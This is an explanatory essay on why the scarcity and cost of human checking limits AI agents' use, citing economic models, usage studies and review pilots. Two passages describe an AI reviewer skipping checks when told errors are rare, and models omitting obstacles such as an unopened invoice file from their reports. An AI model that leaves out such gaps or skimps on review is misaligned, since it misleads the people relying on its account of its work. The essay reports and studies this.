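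Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer trusts an agent too much. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked figures in short financial briefs, 30% of which contained one wrong figure. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped.

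Workers may also have good reasons to skip a check that their employer would want. For example, an hour of checking might save the employer an average of five hours of trouble but save the worker only half an hour. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. No worker in their model is lazy or misinformed, but a slight difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead one to check carefully and the other not to check at all. A more accurate AI can also make some workers' output less valuable to the employer, because it leads them to delegate more and check less.

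### Will human checking become scarce?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. The cost of having an agent do a task falls as computing gets cheaper and data accumulates. The cost of checking the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on the time of experienced people:

```
cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known
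                 ───────────────────────────────────────────────
                              expert's experience
```

A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to fail. Experience helps experts judge results sooner, but it also raises their wages, perhaps by more than the time saved is worth.

In this theory, agents can safely take over a task only if they do it more cheaply than a person and someone can afford to check the result. Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code caught on first, since people can check their output in seconds. They also expect fewer people to be able to check agents' work in future, because agents are taking over the routine work that turns junior staff into experts, and the corrections experts make become training data for the systems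 that replace them.

According to the theory, competition pushes companies to use agents even for work that is hard to check, especially when somebody else bears much of the harm. Catalini told Murray that, for the same reason, attempts to restrict AI to assisting people are unlikely to hold. On this view, the use of agents keeps spreading even though scarce checking limits how much useful work they do. The theory is therefore a poor explanation for the narrow use of agents, even if it is otherwise right.

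One of several objections is that the result follows partly from a definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as part of doing the work once a program can carry it out, as with a software test. Whatever checking remains is therefore human, however little there is. The important question is how much will remain.

Better tools could greatly reduce the cost of checking agents' work. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), another theoretical paper, also treats this cost as an obstacle to using agents, but adds that it should shrink if checking is difficult only because nobody has invested in the tools for it. In an extreme example, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis left people only a few lines to judge.

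Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. This is a problem for judge models, but it doesn't always stop them from helping. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), AI models reviewed and corrected audit documents that other models had prepared. Every reviewing model raised the average score, although some documents got worse.

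The cost formula also counts waiting as work, although an investor who waits five years for a result does not spend five years checking it. Catalini and colleagues justify this by pointing out that someone is responsible for the investment the whole time. But then the scarce resource is partly the willingness to bear risk, which can come from money as well as from expertise. They themselves expect companies to start selling agents' work with a guarantee against mistakes.

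Other economists expect a shortage of human judgement instead. As Catalini and colleagues describe it, Agrawal and his co-authors treat AI as a tool that people operate, so human judgement limits its value and becomes more valuable as the tools improve. Catalini and colleagues think that agents will gradually learn this judgement too, which would leave checking as the lasting constraint. The two views are hard to tell apart in practice, because a manager who rejects an agent's plan is both judging and checking.

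### How institutions ration checking

Institutions that can't check every decision an AI system makes have to choose which ones to check. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that only a weekly sample.

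If the first 100 prescriptions are all sound, a standard statistical rule, which Lijo also uses, gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of such prescriptions are unsound. After 500 sound ones, the limit falls to 0.6%. These limits hold only if the physician notices every mistake and later patients resemble the earlier ones. Mistakes in Utah are also likely to do relatively little harm, because the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The same 500 cases would be much weaker grounds for relaxing review of potentially fatal drugs.

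In scientific publishing, the website arXiv uses a less selective method, limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Researchers use arXiv to share papers before peer review, and volunteers and staff screen the submissions. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators saw more "thin papers of narrow scope". The limit took effect on 1 October, and in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* arXiv called it a stopgap in response to AI. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose that month, to a record 42,152.

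A cap of this kind takes almost no effort to enforce, but it treats careful and careless papers alike. It also can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes recording the checks that researchers already make when they read a paper, and directing further human checking to research that is uncertain, important or neglected. These checks are needed more now that AI has made polished writing easy to produce, because moderators and readers can no longer take polish as a sign of careful work.

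Individual users also check agents' work selectively. In Anthropic's February study, new users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of routinely approving each step. On the API, however, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical in a long task, where mistakes are also harder to find later.

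Reviewers short of time often start with the agent's own account of its work, so omissions from that account are especially harmful. Suppose an agent adding up a year's invoices can't open the file for March. If it totals the other 11 months without mentioning this, the reviewer has no reason to look for a missing file. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the new models failed to mention obstacles of this kind more often than GPT-6 Astra in two of its tests. They did about as well as that model on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. Still, a model that is better overall can be harder to supervise in this respect.

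### Limits that better checks would not remove

An agent needs access to a company's accounts before it can reconcile them. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped to consult its user, it was asking for missing passwords or other access 12% of the time and for approval 11% of the time. These figures come mostly from software projects, where the files are usually on the programmer's own computer. An agent in a large company may need permission from several departments before it can start. Some companies have got much further than others. Each week, 21% of active users at the companies OpenAI calls "frontier firms" use plugins, which extend what its products can do, compared with 9% at typical firms.

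Regulation can keep agents out even where checking is easy. Nolla Health needed the state's approval no matter how well its system had performed in tests. Liability, meaning who has to pay when something goes wrong, can either discourage or encourage the use of agents. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to hire expert checkers where mistakes are expensive for them, as in healthcare and finance, and to use agents with little oversight where the harm falls on others. Stricter liability might therefore slow the spread of agents while increasing checking.

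Only 0.8% of the tool calls in the February study appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Caution may lead people to keep agents away from irreversible actions, or most work may simply contain few of them. Anthropic can't see every check its customers carry out, so human involvement may be higher than 73%.

Users' habits seem to matter a great deal. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily instead of jumping when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that people were learning to trust the tool and finding larger tasks for it. Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier also had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than newer users, after Anthropic adjusted for task,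 model and country. Practice may explain this, but people for whom Claude never worked well have probably stopped using it, which would also raise the longer-term users' success rate.

Few of these barriers remain at OpenAI, where staff have no usage limits and share advice on how to use the tools. In June 2026, they got 99.8% of their AI-generated text from Codex rather than ChatGPT, compared with 63.3% for business customers and 16.5% for people with personal accounts. Other companies may never reach the same level, because OpenAI's staff are also unusually enthusiastic about AI and many of them write software.

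A lack of programming skill appears to be a smaller obstacle to using agents than a lack of subject knowledge. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people in software occupations achieved what the company calls verified success in about 30% of sessions, and people in other occupations in about 26%. Novices at the task succeeded 15% of the time, while people with at least intermediate knowledge succeeded 28% to 33% of the time. An accountant who knows the rules a reconciliation must follow, for example, can state them precisely and notice when the agent breaks one. However, Claude itself rated both the users' knowledge and the outcomes, and experts may simply be better at confirming success in a way that Claude can recognise.

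Price limits some uses of agents, but the model is often the cheapest part of the process. On the GDPval tasks, a professional's work cost an average of $361 and an expert's review $86, while GPT-5's attempt cost about 76 cents. A free model would therefore have reduced the combined cost of the attempt and review by less than 1%. The model's cost matters more on longer tasks. Ten attempts in the VeriHarness experiments cost about $40, which is reasonable for a legal memo but not for a routine email.
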